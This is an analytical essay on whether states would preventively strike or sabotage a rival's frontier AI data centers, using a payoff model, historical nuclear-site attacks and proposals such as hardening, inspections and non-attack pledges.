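People often call this kind of attack preemption. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, uses "preemptive" only for a strike meant to come before an enemy's own attack, and "preventive" for a strike against a growing future threat. By these definitions, the state in the example would be launching a preventive attack. A preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually isn't.

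### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that a later strike would still be in time. Suppose the chance of that is only 40 percent, and the state would not strike if it saw that it was too late. Even with no hardening, waiting is then worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, slightly less than striking now. If AI research sped up so much that a project went from worrying to unstoppable in three weeks, a state could have reason to strike now even if the sites were unprotected.

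The example also assumes that the state eventually learns the truth for certain, that a successful strike removes the threat permanently, and that leaders calmly compare average outcomes. Leaders who consider only the worst case would strike sooner. Changing one number at a time shows which factors matter during the transition.

| Change to the example | Strike now | Wait and see | Choice while the rival hardens |
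|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Strike |
| Retaliation costs 13 | 2 | 2.1 | Wait |
| Retaliation costs 2 | 13 | 5.4 | Strike |
| The chance of a real threat is 20 percent | 0 | 2 | Wait |
| A successful strike prevents only half the loss | −2.5 | 0 | Wait |
| Hardening cuts a strike's success only to 30 percent | 5 | 6 | Wait |

The incentive to strike during the transition disappears once the loss from retaliation, L, exceeds about 12.9, because the value of striking now, 15 − L, then falls below the value of waiting, 0.3 × (20 − L). It also disappears if the state puts the chance of a real threat below 25 percent. The dangerous transition is therefore possible but easy to remove, at least with these numbers.

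The exception is when an attacker has little to lose. If the attacker loses only 2 from retaliation, perhaps because the victim can't tell who did it, striking during the transition is much better than waiting. Mueller makes a similar point about defenses, that a low chance of success is little reason not to try an attack when the attacker has almost nothing to lose.

### How likely states are to attack

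Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more pessimistic result with a different model. In the model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but when they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other. Allowing preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable, as does repeated play, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. Root is more hopeful that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, could give the two countries a reason to work together against its spread.

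Researchers who start from politics tend to be less worried. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent someone else's. The attacker would then be the leader, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Such an attack makes sense if the leader's AI has already improved its chances of success and its defenses against retaliation.

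*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war before when they feared a rival's growing power, but gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough, and the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. The first reason weakens as AI improves, but the threat of nuclear retaliation is much more durable. In the example, if the loss from retaliation is more than 50, a strike isn't worthwhile even when the state is certain that the threat is real.

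The political scientist James Fearon also questions the 100-point loss. He argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a country disarm a nuclear-armed rival or defend itself completely against one. A small, poor country such as North Korea can deter invasion by much stronger ones, and it could still do so if one of them had better AI. Governments that believe this have much less reason to panic about coming second. But a government may not be persuaded that its submarines will stay hidden, and a mistaken belief that they won't can start a war.

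China may not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the Americans succeed first, copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would hurt China too, while espionage would be very valuable.

Nuclear weapons make a large missile attack on American or Chinese data centers unlikely, but they do less to deter small acts of sabotage, such as setting fire to a substation or damaging a cooling system. A government might expect no serious response to sabotage on that scale, especially if it used proxies. Sabotage would also do less damage than a missile attack, though a campus could lose months waiting for transformers. The danger is that the victim guesses who was responsible and retaliates more strongly than the attacker expected.

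### Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

States have attacked each other's nuclear programs several times, which gives some idea of what such attacks achieve. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not started operating. Israel said it had to act before then because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city. Like the attacker in the example, Israel had a limited time to act, though waiting would have increased the danger to civilians rather than reduced the attack's chance of success.

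Iraq was already at war with Iran and didn't retaliate for the attack at the time, so Israel faced little beyond international condemnation. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it started a larger, secret program to enrich uranium. This program was harder to find than the reactor, and inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

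The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, was much quieter. It broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and estimates of the delay range from several months to about two years. Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. No war followed, but Iran built up its own hacking forces, and US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks. For a data center, the equivalent would be a failed training run that the developer restarts from a checkpoint.

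In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection body, had not visited. The strikes did far more physical damage than Stuxnet.

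The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites also made its program harder to monitor. A year later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium and could not carry out its inspections there (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). By November 2026, it still did not know exactly where the underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it contained nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Days later, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume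 at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar during the 2025 campaign, and by March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Nobody knows whether Iran would have tried to build a bomb without the strikes, or how long it would have taken. But an attacker that destroys the known sites and then can't see what replaces them may soon feel it has to attack again.

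Iran had also hardened its Fordow plant by building it inside a mountain. Israel had no bombs that could reach it, but the United States did and used them. The hardening protected the plant from Israeli bombs but gave Israel a strong reason to bring in a more powerful ally.

These cases are an imperfect guide to a race between the United States and China. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so attacking them was comparatively low-risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's, but says that sabotage has typically taken place in wartime. A closer match is the early 1960s, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites. They feared what China might do with a bomb, but decided that an unprovoked attack on so large a country would be worse. China tested its first bomb in October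 1964.

### What the 2026 strikes add

The 2026 strikes on data centers are weak evidence about whether a state at peace would attack one, because the attackers were already at war and had accepted most of the harm that retaliation would bring. In the example, if retaliation would do the state no additional harm, it loses nothing by striking a harmless project and has no reason to wait for better information.

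None of the attackers was trying to stop an AI project either. The strikes do support the idea that attacks mostly cause delay, since Yandex recovered most of its services and data, though its hardware will take longer to replace.

They also suggest that a frontier AI site is more likely to be attacked in a war than sabotaged in peacetime. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either side might hit the other's AI industry to weaken it or to put pressure on its government, even if neither side believed in superintelligence. A training campus would then need protection whether or not anyone had planned to sabotage it in peacetime.

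### Getting through the transition

A state could try to harden its sites quietly. If the rival doesn't know that its chances are about to fall, it values waiting at 12 and striking now at 5, so it waits. This works for measures that attract little attention, such as storing spare parts or keeping checkpoints at a second site. Secrecy is a bad idea for anything a satellite can see. If the rival discovers a half-built bunker and raises its estimate of a real threat from 30 to 40 percent, striking now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 4, which makes the incentive to attack three times as large.

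Hardening is safer when both countries do it at about the same pace. If one country finished first, it would have less to fear from retaliation against its own data centers while its rival's were still exposed. Suppose this cut the harm from retaliation from 10 to 6. With the rival now hardening too, striking would be worth 9 and waiting only 4.2. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, compares AI security with the security of nuclear arsenals, where each country would generally prefer the other's to be strong. He thinks the realistic options for AI may be a joint push for high security or insecurity for both.

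Hardening in smaller steps can also help. A first step that cut the success rate from 50 to 30 percent would leave waiting worth 6, so the state would hold back. At 30 percent, an immediate strike is worth −1, so a second step down to 20 percent would not provoke one. But this works only if the state expects to learn between the two steps whether the threat is real. If it expects to learn only after both, it treats them as a single drop from 50 to 20 percent and has reason to strike before the first.

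Building sites far from cities saves lives if an attack comes, but it may also make an attack more tempting, because a strike that kills nobody may bring less retaliation. Fear of civilian deaths can affect when a government attacks, as it did at Osirak. Mueller notes that a state could make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting valuable sites near civilians. That would be a terrible reason to put a data center in a city, and remote siting is still right. But a government that builds in remote areas should make clear that it would treat an attack on an empty desert campus as seriously as one on a busy site.

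Inspections might help by convincing the worried state that the threat was less likely, and by settling the question while a later strike could still work. In the example, a state that expected an answer before the hardening took effect would go back to comparing 12 with 5.

Inspections help only if rival states believe the inspectors. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor while it was under international inspection. AI is also harder to inspect than a reactor, because a building full of chips looks the same from outside whatever the chips are doing. Brundage suggests keeping accounts of computing power, so that each country could show how it had used most of its chips and reduce the unexplained share to an acceptable level. This seems more practical than trying to prove that no dangerous work is happening anywhere. He warns that earlier arms control agreements took years to research and negotiate,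 so work on inspection would need to start before construction does.

### A promise not to attack

On December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or to help anyone else do so. Pakistan had worried for years that India might bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The two countries exchange lists of the sites and their coordinates every January.

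The agreement has no inspections or penalties, and neither country can be sure the other's list is complete. Even so, they kept exchanging lists after fighting a war over Kargil in 1999. Both had good reason to keep the promise, since attacking the other's reactors could spread radioactive material across the border and invite an attack on their own. The agreement did not slow their weapons programs, and both countries tested nuclear bombs in 1998.

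Mazarr proposes something similar for AI, with formal commitments by the United States and China not to preempt each other's progress. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks they could be a basis for further steps. The promises might only need to add a small penalty for striking. If a government that broke its promise would lose 3 points in allies and reputation, on top of 10 from retaliation, that would be just enough to remove the incentive to strike during the transition.

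An AI agreement could include a similar exchange of lists, so that each government would know which buildings the promise covered. The largest sites are visible anyway, so an attacker would learn little from their coordinates. The lists would need a rule for data centers that one country's companies run in another. An unlisted site would look suspicious if the other side found it.

A promise not to attack AI data centers would be easier to enforce against missile strikes than against covert sabotage, which a government could deny. Better ways of tracing attacks would help, and Mueller sees no real drawback to them. Bombing a data center also doesn't spread radiation, so states would lack one strong reason that India and Pakistan have to keep their promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

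The state with the leading AI project could make a different promise, not to use its AI to threaten other countries' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. This is hard because the promise has to hold after the United States has become far more powerful. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. American leaders might also change, or want different things once they had the power to get them. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

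Patell and Guest think other countries will be easier to reassure if they are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it. Reassurance then only has to bring their fear below the level at which they would attack. In the example, cutting the estimated threat from 30 to 24 percent would be enough. Some of the reassurance would have to involve companies, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. One option in the paper is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow.

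A promise not to attack conflicts with MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain a reckless developer. If the promise worked, a state could race toward superintelligence without worrying about its data centers, just as India and Pakistan continued toward the bomb after agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. As a compromise, states could promise never to attack ordinary cloud services and inference fleets, and to protect training campuses only while their owners accepted inspections. This would be harder to negotiate than a blanket promise, and states would argue constantly over buildings that do both kinds of work.

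### Whether hardening steadies a race or speeds it up

Mazarr argues that hardening and dispersal make a race more stable. He says the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. With missiles in submarines and hardened silos, neither side could gain by striking first, so neither had to act quickly in a crisis. He thinks MAIM does the opposite by making each side's first strike part of the system. The example supports his argument once hardening is complete, because a state that would lose 4 points by attacking has no reason to act on a false alarm.

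The submarine analogy is imperfect because a submarine protects a country's ability to hit back, whereas a hardened training campus protects the project that the rival fears. In the example, hardening cuts the value to the rival of being able to wait and strike later from 12 to 3. The rival will look for another safeguard, and might speed up its own AI project, harden its own sites or prepare a much larger attack. The protected developer also has less reason to avoid alarming others. This argument that hardening speeds up a race resembles the old argument against missile defense.

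How much the loss of insurance matters depends on whether a single project could be decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no single campus is worth starting a war over. If he is right, hardening protects a valuable industry and takes away little that the rival needs. If one training run could settle the contest, the loss would be very serious.

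Another essay in the 2025 collection argues that the long, uncertain period before advanced AI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival, so moving quickly and openly could be safer than moving slowly in secret. Openness would certainly help, but speed could make matters worse because it reduces the chance that a later strike would come in time, which gives a worried state a reason to strike early.

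The choice between protecting AI systems and reassuring rivals is often less stark than this debate suggests. Mueller writes that a state can't maximize both its protection and the reassurance that its vulnerability gives rivals, but that many ways of making AI systems more resilient threaten nobody. Frelinger and Mueller likewise present their plan for a more resilient AI industry as a way to avoid disaster rather than to win the race or slow it down.

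Guards, fences and staff vetting don't remove a state's opportunity to attack with missiles, but they reduce the chance that covert sabotage succeeds, and covert sabotage is probably the attack that states would find most tempting. Spare capacity for an inference fleet should worry a rival very little. It is less clear how much spare transformers for a training campus would worry a rival. They would shorten the delay from almost any attack on the power supply, but an owner can buy them without a long and visible construction project.

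Bunkers and interceptors around a training campus are the measures most likely to frighten a rival. They would take years to build, and the rival could watch the work throughout. Before construction starts, while the rival still sees waiting as better than attacking, a government that wants these defenses should negotiate inspections and a promise not to attack.
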